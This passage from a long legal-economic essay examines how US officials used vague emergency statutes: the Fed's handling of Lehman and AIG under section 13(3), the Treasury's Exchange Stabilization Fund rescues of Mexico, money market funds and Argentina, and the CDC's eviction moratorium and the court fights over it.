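The Fed's treatment of Lehman's New York broker-dealer, the subsidiary that traded securities for clients, fits this account. The subsidiary held few of the group's bad assets and had good collateral, so the Fed lent it tens of billions of dollars in the days after the parent company went bankrupt. The Fed would have been less likely to make that loan if it had simply wanted to end its involvement with Lehman. But it could also have chosen to let the parent company fail and then made the loan to limit the damage.

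The officials' explanation is also stronger for the guarantee than for the loan. No amount of collateral can fully secure an unlimited guarantee, so a lawyer could reasonably have rejected it without examining Lehman's assets. With a loan of a fixed size, a lawyer could compare the amount with the collateral.

### Ball's reconstruction

Laurence Ball (2016), an economist at Johns Hopkins University, tried to make that comparison in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*. He asked whether the Fed could have lent Lehman enough, against good collateral, after the Barclays deal had failed. He drew mainly on the records of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and of Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, along with Lehman's financial statements and the accounts of people involved.

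Lehman reported assets of about $600 billion and liabilities of $572 billion at the end of August 2008. Other financial firms thought it had overvalued its real estate and private equity by between $15 billion and $30 billion. After correcting for this, Lehman's assets were worth between $2 billion less and $13 billion more than its liabilities. These figures are based on the depressed market prices of September 2008, so Ball thinks Lehman was probably solvent if its assets are valued by what they would eventually pay.

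Solvency was not actually a condition of section 13(3) in 2008, and Ball's argument does not depend on it. He imagines the worst possible run, in which every creditor who could demand money did so at once and Lehman could sell nothing:

- With realistic valuations, Lehman had about $570 billion of assets and $570 billion of liabilities.
- About $115 billion of the liabilities was unsecured debt that did not fall due for at least a year, so those creditors could not join the run.
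- The most that Lehman could have needed from the Fed was therefore $570 billion minus $115 billion, or $455 billion.
- Once Lehman had repaid its secured lenders with that money, it could have pledged all $570 billion of its assets to the Fed.

The collateral would have exceeded the loan by $115 billion, or about 25 per cent. Lehman's long-term creditors would have provided this margin, because the Fed would have had a claim on the assets ahead of them. They could therefore have lost a great deal without the Fed losing any money.

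Nobody would have proposed a $455 billion loan. Ball estimates that Lehman would probably have needed $88 billion to stay open for some weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion of assets that the Fed already accepted as collateral at its Primary Dealer Credit Facility, a standing programme for lending to securities dealers. Ball admits that the $88 billion is speculative, but on his figures the loan could have been almost 50% larger before Lehman ran out of eligible collateral. The Fed had already authorised the facility under section 13(3), so lending to Lehman through it probably did not need another vote of the Board.

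Lehman still could not use the facility freely. The Fed refused to admit its London broker-dealer, although from 21 September it admitted those of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. Lehman's New York broker-dealer could pledge only assets that had been on its own books on Friday, 12 September, so it could not gather collateral from the rest of the group. Ball found no clear official reason for this rule. It forced the parent company into default, because the parent had guaranteed many of the London firm's debts. The Fed had no legal power to order Lehman into bankruptcy, but it could produce much the same result by limiting its lending.

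Ball's findings about the Fed's discussions matter even more than his estimates. Fed staff in New York and Washington had been studying Lehman's need for cash since March and had considered several ways to help, including loans from the facility. But Ball found little discussion of whether Lehman had enough collateral in the surviving records up to the bankruptcy, and no discussion of the legal issues under section 13(3).

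The legal explanation seems to have come later. On 23 September, eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. He did not mention collateral or the law. In a speech on 7 October, he said for the first time that Lehman lacked the necessary collateral. In 2010 he said he regretted not being more straightforward, and in his 2015 memoir he wrote that he and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had been deliberately vague because admitting that they lacked the power could have started runs on other firms. This explanation is believable, because Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were in serious trouble at the time, but it also makes Bernanke's public statements poor evidence for either side.

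He testified to the commission that the New York Fed had compared Lehman's collateral with its need for cash and found a large shortfall. The commission wrote to him asking for this analysis and the size of the shortfall in dollars, but Ball reports that he did not answer these questions. The commission also asked Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, for details. Baxter replied that a loan to Lehman's parent company "was never seriously considered". He said officials had decided before the final weekend that the company would have to declare bankruptcy unless a stronger firm bought it.

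Baxter's answer deserves more weight than most later testimony, because it hurts the Fed's case and he had no obvious reason to invent it. He is also one of the three general counsels who later wrote that section 13(3) had ruled out a rescue. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless everyone thought the legal problem too obvious to discuss. But officials who had spent six months studying ways to lend to Lehman would surely have written down that the law forbade it if they had thought so.

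### What "satisfaction" meant

Peter Conti-Brown, a legal scholar who studies the Fed, and Philip Wallach debated the statute on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Conti-Brown had called the Fed's legal explanation "pure spin". In *Lehman the Lemon, or Lehman the Forsaken?*, Wallach replied that Conti-Brown's reading of the statute would let the Fed lend any amount to anyone, as long as it had considered the collateral first. He argued that Congress could hardly have meant to create an unelected body that could spend public money in a crisis with no real legal limit. He took the statute's word "satisfaction" to mean that the Fed could lend only against collateral it genuinely believed to be sound.

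Conti-Brown answered in Notice & Comment's *Why the Fed's Assertion that a Lehman Bailout Would Have Been Illegal is Wrong*. He agreed that a Reserve Bank could not lawfully lend if it expected to lose the money, since it would not then be satisfied. But he argued that the section left that judgment to the Reserve Bank, and that nobody can say with confidence what assets are worth in a panic. Their worth depends partly on what the Fed does, because a rescue raises the value of the collateral behind it. He gives the example of the Crossroads Mall in Oklahoma City, whose loan the Fed accepted as collateral. The Fed ended up owning the mall after it stopped paying.

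He also denied that his reading left the Fed without limits. Section 13(3) divided the decision between the Board, which had to find an emergency, and the Reserve Bank, which had to be satisfied with the security. If a Reserve Bank's president refused, the Board could not lawfully make the loan in that district. But these limits concern who decides, and they do little to restrict what the two can decide when they agree, as the New York Fed and the Board did on nearly everything in September 2008.

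Conti-Brown and Wallach disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think that the Fed had to believe the collateral was adequate, and neither thinks a court would have second-guessed its judgment. They disagree about whether this belief guided the decision. Wallach says that the law "decisively structures the Fed's thinking", even without a judge to enforce it, and that the Fed also had to consider whether the public would accept another rescue. He notes that the Fed showed some willingness to help Barclays complete a purchase, which it would not have done if it had simply ruled out helping Lehman for political reasons. Conti-Brown replies that the officials had a choice and made it knowing the political consequences. He does not claim that it was the wrong choice given what they knew at the time.

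Wallach's defence also too readily equates sound collateral with a solvent borrower. He writes that the Fed thought Lehman was deeply insolvent and so had no power to lend to it. But an insolvent firm can still have enough good assets to secure a particular loan, and the Fed lent to Lehman's broker-dealer after the parent company had gone bankrupt. It is also hard to see how the law shaped the Fed's thinking if, as Ball found, the records contain no discussion of what section 13(3) required for Lehman. Wallach concedes that the Fed's lawyers do not like to show their reasoning, so some of it may have gone unrecorded.

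Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule had argued that officials usually find the authority they want. In a 2017 essay, *What Legal Authority Does the Fed Need During a Financial Crisis?*, Posner found the Fed's refusal to help Lehman hard to reconcile with its generous reading of Section 13(3) in other cases. That section let the Fed lend but not buy assets, and Posner regarded the Maiden Lane companies as a way to buy assets while calling the transaction a loan.

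Ball's comparisons strengthen this objection. The Fed took long-term, hard-to-sell assets from Bear, and from AIG it accepted shares in insurers that had no market price. It accepted low-rated securities and shares from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and Lehman had plenty of both. Many of the more generous decisions came after 15 September, when officials had seen what Lehman's failure was doing to other firms, but the statute had not changed that week. These decisions come close to showing that the legal answer changed with the politics, which would favour Posner and Vermeule's theory, but there is no record of the lawyers giving a different answer before the bankruptcy.

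### The shareholders' challenge over AIG

The only court challenge to these loans came from Starr International, a large AIG shareholder controlled by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg. In 2011 it sued the government for more than $20 billion over the 79.9 per cent stake. AIG is still the only company to have given the government shares in return for a section 13(3) loan.

Alvarez and colleagues defend the government's stake in AIG by arguing that a power to lend includes a power to charge for the risk. Commercial banks often take a right to shares when they lend to a troubled company. The Federal Reserve Act gives the Reserve Banks the "incidental powers" they need to carry on banking, and section 13(3) let the Board set restrictions on each loan. Without the shares, they add, AIG's owners would have kept all the benefit of the public rescue. Starr answered that the Act authorised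 a loan with interest and had no provision for owning the borrower.

After a 37-day trial, Judge Thomas Wheeler of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims accepted Starr's argument in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* (2015). He held that taking the shares was an illegal exaction, meaning that the government had demanded property without legal authority, and he called the government's justification "entirely misplaced". Wallach quotes this passage in Brookings' *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency* and describes the ruling as the first time a court had decisively rebuked one of the government's responses to the crisis.

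Starr nevertheless received nothing. The *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, explains that the judge found the shareholders had suffered no economic loss, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. By this reasoning, a government can charge an illegal price for rescuing a company and still owe its owners nothing. The Federal Reserve (2015) responded on the day of the ruling that its actions had been "legal, proper and effective".

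Both sides appealed. In 2017 the appeals court held that the shareholders lacked standing to bring the claim directly, because any right to object to the new shares belonged to AIG, whose board had already refused to sue. The court set aside the finding of illegality without deciding whether it was correct. SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States* records that on 26 March 2018 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

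The challenge failed, as Alvarez and colleagues say, but the only court to decide whether the Fed could take AIG's shares had ruled that it could not. The case also makes the refusal to help Lehman look more like a choice. On Tuesday, officials were willing to take nearly four-fifths of AIG on a contestable reading of the Act, but two days earlier they had been unwilling to treat Lehman's collateral as sufficient. The comparison is not exact, because the Fed could have lent to AIG lawfully without taking any shares.

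### The narrower power after 2010

Congress largely accepted the Fed's account of the old law and then restricted its emergency lending power further. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 amended section 13(3) so that the Fed may make emergency loans only through a programme or facility with "broad-based eligibility". The Fed may not set up a programme to save a single company from bankruptcy or to take assets off that company's books, and it may not lend to insolvent borrowers. The Treasury Secretary must approve each programme in advance, and the collateral must be good enough to protect taxpayers from losses. In 2015 the Fed adopted a rule that a programme must be open to at least five borrowers.

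According to Alvarez and colleagues, the requirements on collateral and Treasury approval only wrote down what the Fed had done in the crisis. The amendment therefore fits their view that the old section already required full repayment. It also fits their critics' view, since Congress might not have added the requirement if it already existed. The ban on rescuing single companies is clearer, and would make the loans to Bear and AIG illegal today. The Act instead lets the government wind up a failing financial firm in an orderly way.

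The Fed used the new text on a large scale in March 2020, when the pandemic led investors to sell almost everything. It revived its 2008 programme for commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies use to pay everyday bills. It then created others for corporate bonds, for states and cities, and for medium-sized businesses. In many of these programmes, the Fed lent to a special purpose vehicle, as it had with Maiden Lane. The vehicle bought bonds or loans from a class of borrowers, so that no single company was the beneficiary. The Treasury invested in the vehicle and agreed to take the first losses.

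The Treasury's investment allowed the Fed to say that its own loans were secured. Congress provided up to $454 billion for such investments in the CARES Act, the relief law of 27 March 2020. The security that protected taxpayers was therefore partly their own money, but this time Congress had voted to risk it. The corporate bond programmes could have bought $750 billion of debt but bought only about $14 billion, because the announcement alone did much to calm the market. The act also gave the Treasury separate money to lend to airlines and to companies important to national security. In December, Congress closed the Fed programmes that the act had funded.

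The Dodd-Frank limits did not prevent a huge response in 2020, but no large financial firm needed a rescue like Bear's then. The legal difficulty was finding someone to absorb possible losses across whole markets, which Congress could solve with money. If a single firm were failing over a weekend, the Fed could now cite a legal prohibition on rescuing it, and could no longer justify a loan just by being satisfied with the collateral.

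### Whether the law stopped the rescue

The evidence is mostly against the view that section 13(3) prevented a rescue of Lehman. According to Ball, Paulson made the main decision, although the Act gave him no authority over the Fed's loans. He had been heavily criticized over Bear and the government takeover of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and he ruled out public money for Lehman because, he said, "I can't be Mr. Bailout." Officials also underestimated the damage Lehman's failure would cause. A clearer statute would not have changed Paulson's opposition to a bailout or the officials' expectations.

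The officials' decision is easier to defend on the basis of the powers they lacked altogether. Even a well-secured loan would only have bought Lehman time. Without a buyer, it would have needed new capital or an orderly way to close, and in September 2008 no agency could provide either to an investment bank. Paulson and Bernanke may have been less willing to lend because they could not see what would happen when the loan fell due. If so, the law affected their decision because it gave no agency the power to invest in Lehman or wind it up, not because of the collateral rule that Bernanke cited. Ball thinks that even a few months would have helped, since Barclays' shareholders could have voted on a deal or Lehman could have sold its businesses gradually.

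The New York Fed analysis that Bernanke described to the commission would do much to support him if it exists, dates from before 15 September and shows a shortfall in dollars, although someone would still have to explain why Ball's figures are so different. A legal memorandum from the same days on whether section 13(3) allowed a loan to Lehman would be more useful still. It would also help to know why the broker-dealer was limited to the assets it held on Friday, because either a lawyer worried about collateral or a policymaker who wanted the parent company to fail could have written that rule. A draft loan agreement that the lawyers had rejected would be the strongest evidence that the officials wanted to save Lehman and that the law stopped them.

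## Treasury's use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund

On 19 September 2008, three days after the Fed approved its loan to AIG, the Treasury promised to protect investors in American money market funds against losses. No statute mentioned such a guarantee. The Treasury backed it with its currency fund, the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which a Treasury Secretary can commit with only the President's approval. The Clinton administration had used the same fund to rescue Mexico in 1995 after Congress balked, and the Trump administration used it to support Argentina in 2025. Critics objected each time that the Treasury was stretching the law, but no court stopped it.

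### What the Secretary may do

Section 5302 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code governs the fund. With the President's approval, the Secretary of the Treasury "may deal in gold, foreign exchange, and other instruments of credit and securities" that he considers necessary. His dealings must be consistent with U.S. obligations in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) regarding orderly exchange arrangements and a stable system of exchange rates. The Secretary's decisions are final, and no other officer or employee of the government may review them.

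Congress kept two checks on the fund, but neither gives it a vote before the money goes out. The Secretary must send Congress a detailed statement of the fund's agreements and transactions every month. The President must also tell Congress in writing that "unique or emergency circumstances" require any loan to a foreign government that runs for more than six months in any twelve.

The fund's original purpose explains this freedom. In 1934 the Roosevelt administration feared that Britain would use a similar fund to manipulate exchange rates, and wanted to be able to respond. According to the Cleveland Fed's *A New Role for the Exchange Stabilization Fund*, Congress kept the fund outside the annual budget to protect its secrecy, which matters when a government is trading against currency speculators. Congress gave the Secretary sole control so that he could act quickly. It supplied $2 billion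 from a rise in the official price of gold, and the fund has since been financed largely by its own earnings.

At first the Secretary could use the money only to stabilise the exchange value of the dollar. By 1976 the dollar no longer had a fixed rate to defend, so Congress replaced that purpose with the reference to the IMF, which removed the clearest limit on the fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2026) describes the Secretary's authority as "almost unlimited". This is only slightly exaggerated. The Secretary can lend and trade, but the law gives him no obvious way to buy goods and forbids him to pay administrative expenses from the fund.

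Some uses of the fund are legally uncontroversial. In July 2026 the New York Fed, acting for the Treasury, sold euros from the fund to buy Japanese yen, which had fallen to a 40-year low. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for the legal analysis behind the purchase in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), but buying a currency to move its exchange rate fits the wording of section 5302 about as closely as any use could. She had a stronger case in complaining that the Treasury had not disclosed the amount.

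### Mexico, 1995

When the Mexican peso collapsed at the end of 1994, Clinton first asked Congress to approve up to $40 billion in loan guarantees, but too few members were willing to vote for them. On 31 January 1995 he announced that he would use $20 billion from the fund instead. The leaders of Congress joined him in a statement that he had "full authority" to do so. They may well have been relieved that their members would no longer have to vote on an unpopular rescue.

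The plan offered Mexico three kinds of credit: swaps of pesos for dollars for 90 days, swaps for up to five years, and U.S. guarantees of Mexican government securities for up to ten years. The swaps were in effect loans, because Mexico had to return the dollars later and take back its pesos. As security for repayment, customers of Mexico's oil companies paid into an account at the New York Fed, which could keep the money if Mexico defaulted.

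Walter Dellinger, head of the Office of Legal Counsel, concluded in *Use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund to Provide Loans and Credits* (1995) that the plan was lawful. He classed the swaps as loans and the guarantees as a line of credit, so both were dealings in credit. Their stated aim of steadying the peso and preventing disruption in currency markets was consistent with American obligations in the IMF. In any case, he wrote, the statute left that judgment to the Treasury Secretary, whose decisions were final.

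The length of the loans was harder to justify. Since Congress had added the six-month rule in 1977, a President had used the exception only once, for a loan of up to a year to Mexico in 1982. Dellinger admitted that no earlier use had been comparable in size or length, but the statute set no upper limit once the President had declared an emergency. He also cited a Senate committee report that listed political assassinations and unforeseen economic developments abroad as examples of events that might justify a longer loan. Mexico had recently suffered both. The same report urged the government to leave medium- and long-term lending to the IMF wherever possible, which is hard to reconcile with a ten-year guarantee. Dellinger replied that the American credit complemented the IMF's lending to Mexico.

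He also took comfort from Congress's repeated refusal to narrow the law. In 1984, for example, a congressman introduced a bill to stop the Treasury using the fund as a "slush fund to bail out American banks", and Congress did not act on it. Inaction is weak evidence of approval, because most bills fail for reasons that have little to do with their merits.

Dellinger signed the opinion on 2 March, nine days after the Treasury and Mexico signed the agreements. He wrote that his office had given the same advice orally before the signing and had commented on drafts of the Treasury's legal opinion, so the lawyers were involved early enough to object. But if they first gave their advice after 31 January, objecting would have meant publicly contradicting President Clinton and the leaders of Congress. Clinton had not yet sent Congress the formal written notice that the six-month rule required.

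The Treasury had been more cautious about Poland in 1989. It told Congress that a short-term loan from the fund would not be illegal if the Secretary found it necessary and consistent with American obligations in the IMF, but that he probably could not justify that finding. The IMF had made no commitment to Poland, Poland had no assured way to repay, and the Treasury thought the loan would be "much closer to foreign aid". So the Treasury asked Congress for legislation. This suggests that the statute can influence a Secretary even when nobody else will enforce it. But Congress was eager to help Poland that year, so the Treasury risked little by asking.

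In April 1995 Congress passed the Mexican Debt Disclosure Act, which stopped further credit to Mexico from the fund until the President certified, among other things, that the credit would have no projected cost to the United States. He also had to report regularly on Mexico's economy and its debts. The act applied only to Mexico and did not change the Secretary's general power. Mexico repaid its loans early, in January 1997.

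### The guarantee of money market funds, 2008

A money market fund invests in short-term debt that is supposed to be very safe, and tries to keep each share worth one dollar. Many investors treated these funds like bank accounts, although the government did not insure them. The Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of Lehman's debt, and the fund's shares fell to 97 cents after Lehman went bankrupt. According to the New Bagehot Project's *United States*, one of a series of studies of crisis programmes, investors withdrew $439 billion from money market funds between 10 September and 1 October. The Congressional Research Service estimates that they tried to withdraw $250 billion.

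*Memorandum on Use of the Department of the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (Bush, 2008) shows that the Treasury proposed, approved and announced its response in about a day.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 September 2008 | The Reserve Primary Fund reports that its shares are worth less than a dollar |
| 18 September | The Treasury sends President Bush a memorandum recommending a guarantee |
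| 19 September | Bush approves the use of up to $50 billion, and the Treasury announces the guarantee |
| 29 September | Bush replaces his approval with a new one, and the guarantee begins to operate |
| 3 October | Congress bans any future guarantee of this kind |
| 18 September 2009 | The guarantee expires |

The second approval, Bush's *Memorandum on Use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2008), contains no dollar figure, although the Treasury proposal he was approving may have included one. He signed the memorandum on the day the House voted down the $700 billion bailout.

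The guarantee eventually covered about $3.2 trillion of investments, so $50 billion was less than 2 per cent of the total. The Cleveland Fed calculated that the fund held less than $17 billion in dollars, and the Treasury would have to convert the rest before spending it. The Treasury was betting that investors would stop withdrawing once they believed in the guarantee, so it would rarely, if ever, have to pay.

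Treasury's legal case for using the Exchange Stabilization Fund depended on a link between money market funds and exchange rates. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Guaranty Program for Money Market Funds* said that worries about the funds had strained world markets and "significantly heightened volatility in exchange markets". According to Alvarez and colleagues, the Secretary reasoned that the run on the funds would force them to sell assets at low prices, which would weaken the American economy and push down the dollar.

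Each step in this chain is believable, but almost any serious economic trouble can affect a currency. Widespread factory closures or a bad harvest might also weaken the dollar, and the same argument would then let the Treasury guarantee manufacturers or farmers. Congress had also removed the defence of the dollar's value from the statute in 1976, so the Treasury had to show a connection to orderly exchange arrangements more generally. Its announcement described the relevant IMF obligations as ones "to promote international financial stability". That phrase is broader than the statute's reference to exchange rates and makes the guarantee look much less strange.

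The form of the guarantee was easier to defend. According to Alvarez and colleagues, the Treasury agreed to buy assets from a participating fund at a set price so that the fund could repay its investors. Buying assets fits the statute's wording on dealing in securities better than selling insurance does, although the Treasury's announcement also called the programme insurance. Alvarez and colleagues consider the guarantee "novel and creative" but well within the Secretary's discretion.

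The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to monitor the rescue programmes, was less convinced. According to the New Bagehot Project, the panel noted that the Treasury had provided no legal analysis for its authority. It also warned that the Treasury could use the fund for other domestic purposes with a plausible link to international financial stability. But the panel thought the guarantee had worked. The Treasury made no payments and collected $1.2 billion in fees.

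The guarantee also creates a problem for the official account of Lehman. If a run on money market funds threatened exchange rates on 19 September, a run on a bank with hundreds of billions of dollars in debts probably did so on 14 September. The Treasury could have argued that the Exchange Stabilization Fund allowed it to guarantee part of a Fed loan to Lehman, and section 13(3) allowed the Fed to accept an endorsement in place of collateral. A $50 billion guarantee would not have covered all of the $88 billion that Ball thinks Lehman needed, but it could have absorbed the first losses. Lehman's failure may have made officials more inventive. But if this reading of section 5302 was sound, it is hard to accept that no one had any legal means of helping Lehman.

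### Argentina, 2025

In autumn 2025 Argentina's central bank was spending its foreign currency to stop the peso falling before legislative elections on 26 October. On 22 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said all options for supporting Argentina were open. On 9 October he announced a framework for a $20 billion currency swap and said the Treasury had already bought pesos directly, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Launches Financial Rescue of Argentina, Treasury Buys Pesos* (2025). The two governments announced the finished agreement on 20 October, according to Oxford Analytica.

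Under the agreement, Argentina's central bank could exchange pesos for up to $20 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Financial Support to Argentina* (2025) says that the bank drew $2.5 billion in October, and that neither government published the details, including how long the arrangement would last. The $20 billion was more than half of the roughly $35 billion in liquid assets that the Exchange Stabilization Fund held at the time.

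Twelve Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee (2025) questioned whether the Treasury's use of the fund was legal. They asked Treasury Secretary Bessent which provisions of section 5302 he was relying on and whether the Treasury's lawyers had written a formal opinion. They argued that Congress had never meant the fund to provide open-ended bailouts or to buy a foreign currency outright. The objection to buying currency is weak, because the statute expressly allows the Secretary to deal in foreign exchange.

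The administration's motives are more open to criticism. Trump appeared to make the support conditional on a good election result for the party of Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and earlier Argentine crises had generally not spread to other countries. In September 2026 Bessent said he could use "the balance sheet of the US for foreign policy" (The Straits Times, *US treasury chief Bessent backs using US financial power*), which does not help the legal defense of the swap. But the Treasury had used the fund for foreign policy before. The Cleveland Fed describes loans to Yugoslavia in 1988 and Hungary in 1990, whose currencies mattered little to the American economy. A political motive does not make a loan unlawful if the loan also steadies an exchange rate.

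The Treasury's secrecy was legally more doubtful. It refused to publish the agreement, citing national security. In a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2025), Senators Warren and Jeanne Shaheen argued that the Treasury had to give the agreement to Congress under the monthly reporting rule and the Case-Zablocki Act, which governs how the executive informs Congress of international agreements. The Treasury's monthly report disclosed the size of the swap and the amount drawn, but the senators considered this too little to satisfy either law.

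Milei's party did better in the election than some pollsters expected. MDZ's *A un año del rescate de Scott Bessent* (2026) reports that Argentina repaid the $2.5 billion in December, which its central bank confirmed on 9 January 2026. Infobae's *El Secreario del Tesoro de EEUU defendió el salvataje financiero* (2026) reports that Bessent later told a House committee the swap was fully guaranteed and had earned the United States tens of millions of dollars.

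Because Argentina repaid within about two months, the loan did not need a presidential statement under the six-month rule. But the arrangement was still active in February 2026, and if it stayed open beyond April, the Treasury would have had to decide whether an undrawn line is a "credit" under the statute. In 1995 the Office of Legal Counsel treated the Mexican guarantees as a line of credit, although the United States would have to pay only if Mexico defaulted. By that reasoning, Trump should have sent Congress a written statement if the Argentine line stayed open beyond April. *El secretario del Tesoro de EE.UU. abrió la puerta a un nuevo* (Maza, 2026) reported on 4 October that Bessent answered "Sure" when asked whether the United States could rescue Argentina again.

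### The ban of 2008 and its suspension in 2020

Congress responded to the money market guarantee within two weeks. The resulting section of the U.S. Code, *Exchange Stabilization Fund reimbursement*, forbids the Treasury Secretary to use the fund for "any future guaranty programs for the United States money market mutual fund industry". It also required him to use the new bailout money to repay the fund for any losses on the existing guarantee. Congress let that guarantee continue without saying whether it was lawful, and did not stop the Treasury from using the fund to guarantee other industries.

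Congress suspended the ban from 27 March 2020 until the end of the year. A new guarantee could cover only what investors already held on the day before its announcement, and Congress promised to pay any claims that exceeded the fees. The Treasury never issued such a guarantee. The ban did not constrain it after the suspension began, though it may have done so earlier in March.

The Treasury also helped money market funds by agreeing to absorb losses on a group of Fed programmes that included one for them. Of the $215 billion it made available to cover losses across the group, about $20 billion came from the Exchange Stabilization Fund's existing resources and the rest from the CARES Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund and COVID-19* (2020), the Treasury had pledged some of the support before that act passed. The ban covered guarantees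 but did not mention sharing the Fed's losses, even when the purpose was much the same.

### Why nobody stopped the Treasury

Mexico and Argentina wanted the dollars, and the money market funds chose to join the guarantee and pay for it, so none of them had a reason to challenge the Treasury's authority to help them in court. Taxpayers generally had no standing to sue, and members of Congress usually cannot sue merely because the executive has bypassed them.

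A competitor might have had a better case. Banks could have claimed a real injury if savers had moved their money into newly guaranteed funds. But the Treasury wanted to avoid causing a run on the banks, so it guaranteed only balances held on 19 September 2008. This also left the banks, the most likely plaintiffs, without that claim. In 2025, American soybean farmers could have complained that the swap helped their Argentine competitors, but they would have struggled to show that it had cost them sales, because Argentina had also briefly suspended its export taxes in September.

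The Treasury also had the money, whereas Truman would have needed money from Congress to compensate the steel companies. Congress had funded the Exchange Stabilization Fund decades earlier, so it could block a particular use only by passing a new law, which a President could veto. Congress has passed narrow laws about Mexico and money market funds, and in 2025 members introduced bills to bar support for Argentina. But the core of the Secretary's power has hardly changed since the 1970s.

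These cases support Posner and Vermeule's claim that officials can usually find authority when they want it, at least if they already have money to spend and the recipients want the money. But all three rescues avoided a loss, which made them easier to forgive. If Mexico had defaulted on $20 billion, or the Treasury had exhausted the fund on money market claims, Congress might have rewritten section 5302 altogether.

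The cases do not show how a court would treat a power to give orders that the government had interpreted too broadly. The Secretary can "deal" in something only with a willing counterparty. If he had ordered money market funds to stop paying investors in 2008, no words in section 5302 would have allowed it, and every fund manager would have had standing to sue. He achieved something similar by contract, since a fund that made a claim had to suspend withdrawals and close. This bound only the funds that had signed up, but most of the few that stayed out invested only in Treasury securities and had little need for a government guarantee.

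## American pandemic orders and the courts

The rescues of 2008 offered money to firms that wanted it. In September 2020, by contrast, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, used a similarly old and vague statute to bar landlords nationwide from evicting certain tenants. The landlords had standing, lawyers and a reason to sue, as did the employers, states and travellers who objected to later federal orders.

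### A quarantine law applied to housing

In March 2020, Congress passed the CARES Act, which halted evictions for 120 days in properties with federal assistance or federally backed mortgages. This covered about a quarter of the country's 43 million renters. The protection expired in July, and Congress did not renew it. The CDC then issued its own order, which covered rented homes of every kind.

The CDC's *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions To Prevent the Further Spread of COVID-19* (2020) protected tenants from eviction if they declared, under penalty of perjury, that they met an income test, had lost income or faced large medical bills, were paying what they could, and would likely end up homeless or in crowded housing if evicted. They still owed the rent. A landlord who evicted them risked a heavy fine and a year in jail.

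The CDC relied on section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944, printed in the U.S. Code as *Regulations to control communicable diseases* (2018). Its first sentence lets the Surgeon General make the regulations he thinks necessary "to prevent the introduction, transmission, or spread of communicable diseases" from abroad or between states, a power the CDC now holds. The second sentence lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals or articles, and ends with "other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary". Officials had mostly used the section to quarantine infected people and to ban the sale of animals that carry disease, such as small turtles with salmonella.

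The theory was that evictions would spread the virus by pushing tenants into shared homes. In a census survey, 32 per cent of renters said they would move in with friends or family if evicted. People who share a home with an infected person are about six times as likely to catch the virus as other close contacts. Some evicted tenants would cross a state line, and infections that spread within one state would eventually reach others.

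The CDC had the least evidence for interstate spread, the last step in its argument and the one the statute made essential. The agency admitted in *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions in Communities With Substantial or High Transmission* (2021) that its data on this were limited, but noted that 15 per cent of the 35 million Americans who move each year go to another state. It had better evidence that evictions spread the virus at all. One study it cited found that sixteen weeks after states lifted their own eviction bans, they had about twice as many new infections as states that kept them, though with a wide margin of error.

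Congress briefly endorsed this improvised legal theory in December 2020, when it extended the CDC's order by a month, to 31 January 2021. The CDC then extended the order three times on its own authority, finally to 31 July.

### The ruling of June 2021

Associations of estate agents and property managers in Alabama and Georgia sued. In May 2021 a federal judge in Washington ruled that section 361 did not authorise the order and vacated it, cancelling it for everyone. She then stayed her judgment while the government appealed, and the appeals court left the stay in place, so the order remained in force.

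On 29 June the Supreme Court also left the order in place, by five votes to four. Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, wrote in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* that the CDC had exceeded its authority (Kavanaugh, 2021). He voted to keep the order anyway because it had only a few weeks to run and states could use the time to pay out rental aid. He added that extending it past 31 July would need new legislation.

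A justice who considered an emergency measure unlawful let it continue for another month, much as Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule would expect. But he told the government that he would probably not do so again. The four dissenters gave no reasons, so the Court itself had still not ruled on what section 361 allowed.

### Three days without an order

Congress passed no legislation, and the order expired on Saturday, 31 July. The next day President Joe Biden asked the CDC to consider a narrower order for counties with many infections. On Monday the White House press secretary announced that the CDC's director and her team had been "unable to find legal authority" for such an order (Psaki, 2021, *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki on Eviction Prevention Efforts*). She also attributed Kavanaugh's remark about new legislation to the Supreme Court as a whole, which made the legal obstacle sound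 firmer than it was.

On Tuesday the CDC issued the order, to run until 3 October. It covered counties with substantial or high transmission, then more than 80 per cent of all counties.

For Posner and Vermeule, the CDC's reversal is a very clear example of a legal answer changing with the politics. Daily cases had risen from 19,000 to 103,000 during July as the Delta variant spread. That explains why the government wanted an order, but not why the legal answer changed, because the variant was spreading just as fast on Monday. Over the weekend, Democrats in Congress had pressed the White House hard, and one of them, Cori Bush, had slept on the Capitol steps in protest. The lawyers could describe the August order as new and more limited, but the CDC had been unable to justify a limited order the day before.

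Shortly before the announcement, Biden told reporters that most of the constitutional scholars he had consulted thought a new order was "not likely to pass constitutional muster", though several thought it worth trying (*Remarks on the COVID-19 Response and National Vaccination Efforts*, 2021). The dispute was mainly about the statute rather than the Constitution. Biden added that the litigation would probably give the states more time to pay out rental aid.

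From Saturday night until Tuesday, the government wanted to halt evictions but did not, because it lacked the authority. Officials then acted anyway, accepting that they would probably lose in court.

### What 23 days were worth

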